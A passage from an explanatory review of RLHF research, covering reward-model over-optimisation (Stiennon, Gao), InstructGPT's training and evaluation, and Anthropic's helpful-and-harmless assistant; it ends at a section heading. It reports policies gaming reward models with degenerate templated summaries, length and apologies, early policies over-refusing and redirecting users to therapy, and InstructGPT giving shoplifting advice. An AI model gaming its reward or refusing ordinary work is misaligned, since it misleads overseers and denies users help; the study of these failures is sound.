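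Other tests found weaknesses. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edit 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. In about 42% of cases, the 6.7B model also scored a post's title higher when it was written twice than when it was written once. The researchers then took summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3B model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time. Most of its training posts came from people asking for advice, so it had probably learned to associate the question with good summaries.

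### Comparison with ROUGE

Before this work, researchers usually evaluated summaries with ROUGE, a family of measures that count how many words or phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. A summary can share most of the reference's words and still get the meaning wrong. If the reference is "I forgot to send my boss my schedule", then "My boss forgot to send my schedule" contains seven of its eight words but changes who forgot.

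ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the 6.7B feedback model. The 6.7B reward model agreed with labelers 62% of the time on these harder pairs, where labelers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. ROUGE was therefore least useful for comparing summaries from the best models, and it even scored the feedback models slightly below the supervised ones on Reddit.

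The researchers also tried optimising for ROUGE, which is a formula rather than a learned score. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N summaries and a program keeps the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, and a larger N means stronger optimisation. Quality peaked with both kinds of score, but with ROUGE it peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models.

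### When a higher score meant a worse summary

To find the point where further optimisation stops improving the summaries, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier 1.3B reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted that labelers would like the summaries even more, but they liked them less. Eventually, higher reward model scores went with lower human preference.

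The main policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) from their starting models. The most heavily optimised policy reached about 250, which over a 48-token summary makes each chosen token about 180 times as likely, on average, as it was before. One Reddit user wrote that the fridge was broken, the landlord would not repair it, and all they wanted was a cold beer. This policy's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a plea for help. Its other samples followed almost the same template, whatever the post was about.

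These summaries still conveyed the rough gist, so the policy kept some of what the reward model got right. The constant pleas for help resemble the "What should I do?" error, a small bias in the reward model that the policy learned to follow consistently during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a more recent example, in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies and the policy exploited this until training collapsed.

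### The scaling laws of Gao and colleagues

Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive because every point on the curve needs new comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions. Smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised against a proxy and could check the gold score at any stage.

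They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score R, counted from zero at the start:

best-of-n sampling: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and returns to zero at d = 5. The peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. If a better proxy halves β, the peak moves to d = 5 and the gold score there doubles to 2.5. In the experiments, larger proxies had smaller values of β, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak for a given size.

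The team chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it still held up to n = 60,000, which is more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

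In these experiments, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance from the initial policy. It only stopped the policy from moving as far, as ending training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings, but if it holds more widely, the penalty is useful only for keeping the policy from moving too far.

The researchers also asked why quality falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent random noise, and both vary by the same amount. Choosing high-scoring responses then selects partly for luck, and only half of the apparent gain is real. The real gain still grows as the apparent gain does, so this kind of noise can't make quality fall. The researchers think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were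 better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

The synthetic setup measures the gap between a proxy and the model that labelled its data, and assumes that those labels are right. It would not detect a failure like the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object, because the mistake there was in the labels. The paper also warns that its formulas could break down for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the systems it tested could not do.

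### The same curve with other methods

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

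Over-optimisation also appears when an AI judge replaces human comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models to answer medical and scientific questions. A cheap AI judge checked each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and every 20 steps a stronger judge from another company graded the models on different questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge would not explain why one score fell while the other rose.

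Their remedy was to ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying any one of them. On the science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without this change and 16.4 points with about half of the criteria left out. The method adds almost no overhead and clearly helps, but most of the decline remained.

### More comparisons and more rounds

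Gao and colleagues could not give a clean rule for how the amount of data affects over-optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

In this argument, the quality of each possible response is a random draw from a normal distribution. The best of N draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. A limit of K lets the policy pick roughly the best of eᴷ responses, while M comparisons give information about at most 2M responses. The smaller of these two numbers limits how good the chosen response can be. Developers should therefore let K grow in step with log M, because a tighter limit wastes information and a looser one risks over-optimisation.

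This implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, the gain did grow about that slowly, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, and their labels came from a model, so the rule still needs testing with human labels and reinforcement learning.

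Researchers can also collect new comparisons from the latest policy and repeat the loop. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same distance d into k rounds would add β × d × log k to the final gold score. Each extra round would help less, with a second adding 0.69 × β × d and a fourth only 0.29 × β × d.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF with simulated labelers and a small policy of 410 million parameters. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but gains flattened after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after four. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds, as Stiennon and colleagues had done in 2020, worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was safest, because policies that continued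 from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

### Length as a loophole

Length is the best-documented feature that reward models overvalue. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among those people choose in preference datasets, so a reward model can easily learn to use length as a proxy for quality. Rubrics have a similar problem. In one set that the paper cites, 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward including something, and longer answers satisfied more of these criteria.

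Evaluations now commonly correct for length, according to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), but correcting for it in training is harder. In the 2024 work on DPO and similar methods, a length correction did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that removing one bias redirects optimisation towards others that tend to occur with it, most likely flattery and expressed confidence. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while some of the best current ones overcorrect and penalise them.

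It is also unclear how much to correct for length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often want detail, and that detailed answers are naturally longer. A reward model that ignored length might therefore predict human preferences less well. *One Bias After Another* sets a narrower target using mathematics questions, where short and long answers can be equally correct. Under this target, length may still affect the score, but wordiness alone should never make a reward model rank a wrong answer above a right one.

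## InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022)

Stiennon and colleagues trained a model only to summarize text, and could tell labelers exactly what a good summary was. Ouyang and colleagues, an OpenAI team that shared four members with the earlier one, applied almost the same method to whatever OpenAI's customers typed into its language models. Customers wanted stories, advertisements, translations, reading lists and explanations of code, and no single standard covers all of these. The resulting InstructGPT models have 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the smallest model's answers to those of GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, which has 175 billion parameters.

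### Why OpenAI wanted a model that follows instructions

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let customers' software send text to the model and get text back. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it often failed to do what a customer asked. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 replied with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Customers could get better results with a few-shot prompt, which puts several worked examples before the real question.

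*OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022) reports on a talk that Ouyang gave at Scale AI, which supplied some of the project's labelers. The team was already studying human feedback when OpenAI was preparing to launch its API, and one member suggested building a more user-friendly way to interact with the models. Ouyang said that making the original models reliable enough for commercial use took a surprising amount of work and was sometimes impossible.

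### Where the prompts came from

Training InstructGPT required instructions, but customers rarely sent GPT-3 any, so labelers wrote the first prompts themselves. Some made up arbitrary tasks, and some wrote an instruction with several example questions and answers. Others wrote prompts based on what people applying for API access said they wanted to do. To protect the applicants, a separate labeler first turned the applications into vague task descriptions.

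OpenAI trained a first model on labelers' answers, using supervised fine-tuning alone, and released it as a beta in early 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for typing directly to a model, and their prompts became the main source of data. OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. It did not use prompts from customers' finished products. It removed personal information from the training prompts, took at most about 200 prompts from each customer, and tested its models only on prompts from customers who had contributed none to the training data.

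Nearly half of the customers' prompts (46%) asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas and 8% were chat. Summarising, the whole of the previous project, made up 4%. The prompts went into three datasets:

| Dataset | Training prompts | Written by labelers | From customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
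| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The labeler-written prompts for supervised fine-tuning are less varied than their number suggests, because the team made several training examples from one instruction by combining it with different sets of a labeler's sample questions and answers.

### Choosing and instructing the labelers

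The team hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Some prompts touched on sensitive subjects, so it looked for people who would notice when a text might upset someone. Candidates took a screening test with four parts:

- They flagged sensitive prompts and answers, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- They ranked several outputs for the same prompt, again for comparison with the researchers' rankings.
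- They wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The team made the final choice subjectively, using rough cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average grade of 6 on the third. The fourth part was a substitute for choosing a diverse group directly, because the law did not allow the team to hire by demographic criteria.

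Nineteen labelers answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and almost 90% had a university degree. Seventeen of the 19 said the pay was fair. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge in the checklist attached to the published paper that they did not report the hourly wage or the total spent on labelers.

Labelers had to work out what the writer of each prompt wanted and skip the prompt if this was too unclear. They judged answers on whether they were helpful, truthful and harmless. In one example from the instructions for the final evaluation, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A truthful answer has to reject the premise, and "It's not totally clear" is not good enough. For borderline cases, labelers were to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them.

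These criteria can conflict, most obviously when a user asks for something harmful. Labelers put helpfulness first when labeling the training data. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, because the researchers cared most about these. Labelers could still prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless answer if it was much more helpful and the subject was not high-stakes, like medicine or law. Ouyang and colleagues did not train the model on the evaluation priorities because it would then have had to refuse some requests. How much a model should refuse depends on the application, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

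### Demonstrations, then rankings

In the first stage, GPT-3 learned to imitate the labelers' example answers. The usual measure, how well the model predicts answers it has not seen, showed overfitting after one pass through the data. But reward model scores and labelers' ratings kept improving with more passes, so the team made 16. The team also used the reward model to pick the best supervised model, which makes that model a reasonably strong baseline for judging what reinforcement learning added.

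For the second stage, labelers saw between four and nine outputs for each prompt. They rated each from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violence, and then ranked the whole set. Ranking gets many comparisons out of one reading of the prompt, because K outputs contain K × (K − 1) / 2 pairs:

- 4 outputs give 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 comparisons
- 9 outputs give 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 comparisons

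The 33,207 prompts therefore produced somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which the team dropped.

These comparisons are not independent of one another. When the researchers shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. In a ranking of nine outputs, each output appears in eight comparisons, so the model could train on the same text eight times in one pass. The team instead put all the comparisons for a prompt into the same training batch and averaged their losses:

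loss for one prompt = the average, over all its pairs, of −log P(the higher-ranked output preferred)

Suppose a labeler ranks four outputs A, B, C and D, from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.5. The model has B and C in the wrong order, so that pair has the largest loss, 0.85. The other five pairs have losses between 0.20 and 0.47, and the average over all six is 0.44. The training step then adjusts the model for all six pairs at once.

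This fixed the overfitting and clearly improved the reward model's predictions on new comparisons. It also reduced computation, because the model scores each output once and that score is used in every pair, so nine outputs need nine passes through the model instead of 36. Averaging also stops a prompt with nine outputs from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might predict choices better, but its training was less stable, which was a problem because the value function started as a copy of the reward model. Running both at that size would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. All three policies used the same reward model, so differences between the InstructGPT models reflect the size of the policy.

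### Reinforcement learning and the alignment tax

In the third stage, PPO trained the policy on customers' prompts for 256,000 episodes, or about eight answers per prompt. The policy started from a separate model, not the supervised baseline described above. That model had made only two passes through the demonstrations, with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in.

Training on customers' prompts made the model worse at other things. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability that comes with making a model do what people want. They worried that a high tax would encourage developers to keep using models that were more capable but less aligned. To reduce it, they added a second term to the training objective:

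objective = average of [r − β × log(p / p₀)] + γ × average of log p(pretraining text)

The first term is the penalised reward from earlier projects. The second rewards the policy for predicting text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The coefficient γ sets the strength of this second term, and the team used 27.8. For each answer the policy wrote, it also trained on eight pieces of pretraining text, which doubled the training time. The paper uses "PPO" for models trained without the second term and "PPO-ptx" for models trained with it. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

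The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models on four public tests. SQuADv2 and DROP consist of questions about passages, and DROP's often require arithmetic or counting. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the continuation of a text that makes sense. Higher scores are better on all four tests, but the scales differ.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with examples in the prompt | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
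| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The pretraining term recovered most or all of the lost performance when the prompt included examples, but very little on DROP without examples. The supervised model had done almost as badly in that setting, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause of the loss there.

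Strengthening the KL penalty, a simpler possible remedy, didn't work. In tests on the 1.3B model, the team raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, but scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not recover, and the reward fell sharply. The scores probably stayed low because the penalty only compares the two models' answers to customers' prompts, which include little translation or reading comprehension. The pretraining text covers a much wider range.

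Ouyang and colleagues warn that the pretraining term could bring back undesirable behaviors present in the pretraining data. On TruthfulQA, a test made of questions that invite common misconceptions, human evaluators found that PPO models of every size improved on GPT-3, but the 1.3B PPO-ptx model, which was trained with the pretraining term, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

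### What labelers preferred

On prompts from customers whose data the team had not used for training, labelers preferred answers from the 175B InstructGPT to those from the 175B GPT-3 85% of the time. To give GPT-3 a better chance, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for examples to put in front of its prompts, and the team kept the set that the reward model scored highest. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to this few-shot version 71% of the time.

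Labelers also preferred the outputs of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. The smaller model could be preferred without knowing as much, because GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task, and a modest answer is more useful than fluent text that doesn't address the question. OpenAI similarly describes the method as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to bring out through prompts alone.

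The test prompts came from people using an earlier InstructGPT model, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. So the team repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results were much the same, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

The team also fine-tuned a 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two public collections of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. InstructGPT used far fewer demonstrations, but they were closer to what customers wanted. Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The result therefore shows that FLAN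 and T0 were poor preparation for customers' prompts, but it is weaker evidence about instruction datasets in general.

Training InstructGPT took far less compute than pretraining GPT-3, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day. For the 175B model, supervised fine-tuning used 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO-ptx used 60, or about 0.1% and 1.6% of the pretraining figure. These numbers exclude the labelers' work, but Ouyang and colleagues say that even with data collection and experimental runs, the total cost was a fraction of GPT-3's. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

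InstructGPT became the default on OpenAI's API in January 2022. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, the deployed versions used the same human data as the models in the paper but a slightly different training method. OpenAI later said it had trained several of its instruction-following models from this period by supervised fine-tuning on labelers' demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. This method still relies on human judgements but doesn't use a reward model or PPO.

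### What reinforcement learning added

The comparison with GPT-3 combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On overall preference, each made a clear difference. Labelers liked GPT-3 least, then few-shot GPT-3, then the supervised models, and the PPO models most. InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons with the 175B supervised model. On more specific measures, the two stages had quite different effects:

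| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented information (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Suitable for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Toxicity after a request to be respectful (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Uncertainty between paired sentences about gender (higher means less bias) | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.737 |

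The first four rows come from OpenAI's announcement and the last from the paper's results for the 175B models.

The first row covers tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. In the paper's headline result, InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). The announcement gives 17.2% for InstructGPT and does not explain the difference. The supervised model did much better than either figure, at 7.8%, so the whole improvement came from supervised fine-tuning, and part of it was lost during reinforcement learning.

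There are at least two plausible reasons. One is that the supervised model learned to write short answers, which leave less room for invention, because half of the labelers' answers to their own prompts were 18 tokens or shorter. The other is that labelers put helpfulness above truthfulness when they ranked outputs for training, so a fuller answer with an invented detail could rank above a sparse, accurate one. The researchers did not test either explanation. Lin, Gao and colleagues later found that the standard alignment process often makes models state more false facts, with causes in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. One cause is training on information that is new to the model, which encourages it to make things up. InstructGPT's problem on these tasks, however, appeared after the supervised stage.

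The pattern was reversed on TruthfulQA, where supervised fine-tuning did not help and InstructGPT scored almost twice as high as GPT-3. An automatic grader showed an even larger gain, but two outside researchers, thanked in the paper's acknowledgements, pointed out that it overstated the PPO models' improvement. When told to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, the PPO models tended to give truthful but uninformative replies, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood confidently.

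Toxicity fell only a little, and nearly all of the fall came from supervised fine-tuning. When not asked to be respectful, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, the 175B InstructGPT had a toxicity score of 0.400, compared with 0.285 for GPT-3 and 0.256 for the supervised model. Reinforcement learning had made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to be offensive.

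The bias test gives a model two sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measures how strongly it favours either one, stereotypical or not. A score of 1 means no preference and 0 means complete certainty. InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3, but when both were asked to be respectful, InstructGPT's score fell to 0.696 while GPT-3's rose to 0.796. The researchers found no clear pattern of stereotypes and suggest that instructed models are more certain of their choices.

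Some of InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the supervised model may reflect a difference in training data. About 89% of the supervised training prompts came from labelers, whereas 80% of the reward model's prompts and all of the PPO and test prompts came from customers. The models trained with reinforcement learning had therefore seen far more of the kind of request on which labelers judged them. As in the summarising project, no supervised model was trained on an equal amount of human work, so it remains uncertain how much reinforcement learning itself contributed.

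### Mistakes and unexpected abilities

Even the largest InstructGPT model made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain leave its altered state. Few training prompts contained false premises, so the model had little chance to learn to reject them. It also struggled with requests that set several conditions.

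Another fault was that InstructGPT hedged on questions with obvious answers, probably because of the instructions to labelers. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it said that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed factors that might matter. The team had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. It suspects that the labelers came to favour hedging and that the reward model learned this preference.

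InstructGPT also followed some kinds of instruction that were rare in its training. It wrote a story in French about a time-travelling frog, but when given the same request in Swedish, it answered mostly in English. It could explain short programs, with some errors, and Andresen reports that none of the labelers were programmers. Ouyang suspected that this ability to follow rare kinds of instruction came from the variety of customers' prompts. The team showed only selected examples and did not measure how often the model succeeded.

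### Whether the model follows the user's intentions

Ouyang and colleagues set out to make models act as their users intend. They couldn't measure this directly because labelers, not users, judged the answers. Harm was also hard to measure. The team first asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because the answer depended too much on how someone might use the text. The team then asked narrower questions, such as whether the output insulted a protected group.

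The preference results are harder to interpret because labelers' priorities changed between training and evaluation. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs under different instructions from those used to train its reward model, so it had not simply learned to satisfy the evaluation's instructions. But most customers' prompts probably did not force a choice between being helpful and being harmless. Labelers marked only 7% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive, and sexual, violent or abusive outputs were too rare on customers' prompts to show any significant difference between models. When the researchers created such a conflict by asking how to shoplift without getting caught, InstructGPT suggested using less closely watched parts of the store, switching bar codes and bribing an employee. They describe this tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps the models' greatest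 limitation.

The users were also unrepresentative of the public. More than 96% of the data was in English, and the true share may have been 99% or higher, because the language-identification program made mistakes. For most of the project, customers had to join a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased it towards those employees' contacts. Customers may also want things that their own users do not, such as a model that keeps people on a company's site for as long as possible.

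The team ran two tests to see whether InstructGPT had merely learned its labelers' tastes. First, it hired new labelers who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. Second, it divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of the remaining group with 69.6% accuracy.

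A drop of less than three points is small, and 72.4% is close to the 73% rate at which labelers agreed with one another. The reward model had clearly learned something that its labelers shared. But the new labelers came from the same two suppliers, and the five groups had all passed the same screening test, read the same instructions and asked questions of the same researchers. Neither result can show whether people outside this pool would agree. The difference between InstructGPT and GPT-3 was also large enough that people with quite different tastes could easily prefer the same model.

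### Whose preferences these are

According to Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT reflects the preferences of its labelers, its researchers and OpenAI's customers, whose prompts determined which tasks the models were trained on. The researchers influenced the models by writing the labelers' instructions and settling hard cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. They also say that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and that not everyone would accept the compromises.

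The average preference may not be the right target even among labelers. If a text mainly affects a minority group, the researchers suggest giving more weight to labelers from that group. Their data made this difficult because most comparisons had only one labeler, to keep costs down. The reward model therefore could not distinguish a choice that every labeler would make from one on which they would split evenly.

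*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labelers. They may act as an extension of the designers, applying the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, for example about whether an answer is true or whether a community would find it offensive. Or they may have authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the population. According to Coyne, this authority requires a random or representative sample and designers who agree to be bound by the result.

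InstructGPT's labelers were mainly an extension of the researchers. The screening test compared their labels with the researchers' own, which Coyne treats as a clear sign of this role. The question about cultural groups fits the evidence role better, since it was meant to find people with knowledge the researchers might lack. None of the labelers had authority in Coyne's sense. How to interpret the 73% agreement rate depends on the labelers' role. A high rate is good if they are standing in for the researchers, because disagreement is then mostly error. But if they are supposed to represent the public's range of views, there is no reason to expect a high rate, and it might even mean the group is too uniform. Coyne recommends splitting the work by subject and choosing the role that suits each part, so that the people who check facts need not be the people who decide what counts as offensive.

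Labelers' answers also may not express preferences at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. They looked for people who answered inconsistently in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These effects are large, but they do not prove that the new verdicts are better, because removing people also changes whose views count.

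The criticism applies more to some of the InstructGPT labelers' judgements than to others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better, as when GPT-3 replies to a question with more questions. They are most concerned about judgements of values and harm. They also point out that one labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each labeler could be consistent, so a consistency check would not reveal the difference.

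Ouyang and colleagues suggested that developers might one day fine-tune or prompt models to represent particular groups, and let each group use its own model. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested the prompting approach on reward models, using controversial topics on which groups disagree. The reward models matched the views of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes systematically rewarded harmful stereotypes. Prompting them to take a particular group's perspective was not enough to correct this.

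## Chat assistants after InstructGPT

After InstructGPT, developers changed its training loop one part at a time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, collected separate human judgements of helpfulness and harm, and later used an AI model to judge harm instead. Other researchers found ways to train without a separate reward model or without PPO's value function. For tasks with a known answer, a program could replace human preferences.

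### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

InstructGPT's labelers had to weigh helpfulness against harm within a single ranking. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the two kinds of judgement separately for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Labelers chatted with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, which offered two responses at each turn. In helpfulness conversations, labelers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response. In harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. The reward model then learned to score the other response higher.

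Nobody wrote demonstrations for this project. The first model had learned to behave as though its prompt contained sample conversations with a good assistant. Later responses came from best-of-N sampling and then from policies trained with RLHF:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-N sampling, usually with N = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
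| RLHF policies, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave their labelers much less guidance than OpenAI had. They mostly let labelers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and selected them for the quality of their writing, not for their agreement with the researchers. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Labelers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 73–77% in OpenAI's summarization project. Bai and colleagues hoped that variety would make up for the lack of checking.

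On a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the reward model scored the better response higher 86% of the time, while people in another group's study averaged 75%. Its worst errors concerned honesty. On a question about US presidential elections, it scored a detailed, confident and subtly wrong answer much higher than an admission of ignorance. The researchers had told labelers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and labelers often preferred responses with broken web links.

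The goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted sharply. A reward model trained mainly on comparisons for one goal did much worse than chance on comparisons for the other, though a model trained on both could handle both. Early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusals are easy to learn and hard to improve on, so these policies were overtrained on harmlessness while their helpfulness still had much room to improve.

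Bai and colleagues attributed the problem partly to their instructions, which told labelers to choose the more harmful response. The conversation then continued from that response and got worse. The data contained examples of what to avoid but few good replies to harmful requests, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts reduced the problem. For future work, they recommended that labelers choose the best response instead.

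### Weekly updates

For about five weeks, the team retrained its reward models and policies roughly once a week and gave labelers the new policies to use. It wanted comparisons between good responses, which are harder to judge and on which the reward model was least reliable. The final reward model predicted labelers' choices with 74% accuracy for responses from the first model, 70% for best-of-N responses and 67% for responses from the RLHF policies.

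To test whether fresher data helped, the researchers trained two policies on equal amounts of helpfulness data. One used 44,000 comparisons of the first model's responses, and the other used about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Labelers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence for collecting comparisons from improved models, but the mixture also included best-of-N responses, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of weekly updates.

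The team used a KL coefficient of 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty took less than 0.1 off the reward, and they thought it might be unnecessary. They still saw over-optimisation. To measure it, they split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one of the two. The two models gave the policies similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. This test needs no new labels, but it cannot detect mistakes that both reward models share.

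Anthropic's results on the alignment tax were more encouraging than OpenAI's. RLHF made small models worse at standard language tests, but the two largest models improved on almost all of them, without any pretraining text mixed into the RLHF training. Anthropic's tests and training methods both differed from OpenAI's, so it is unclear which difference explains the better results. Labelers preferred the final assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but the researchers warned that this might not hold for real tasks.

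### An AI critic with written principles

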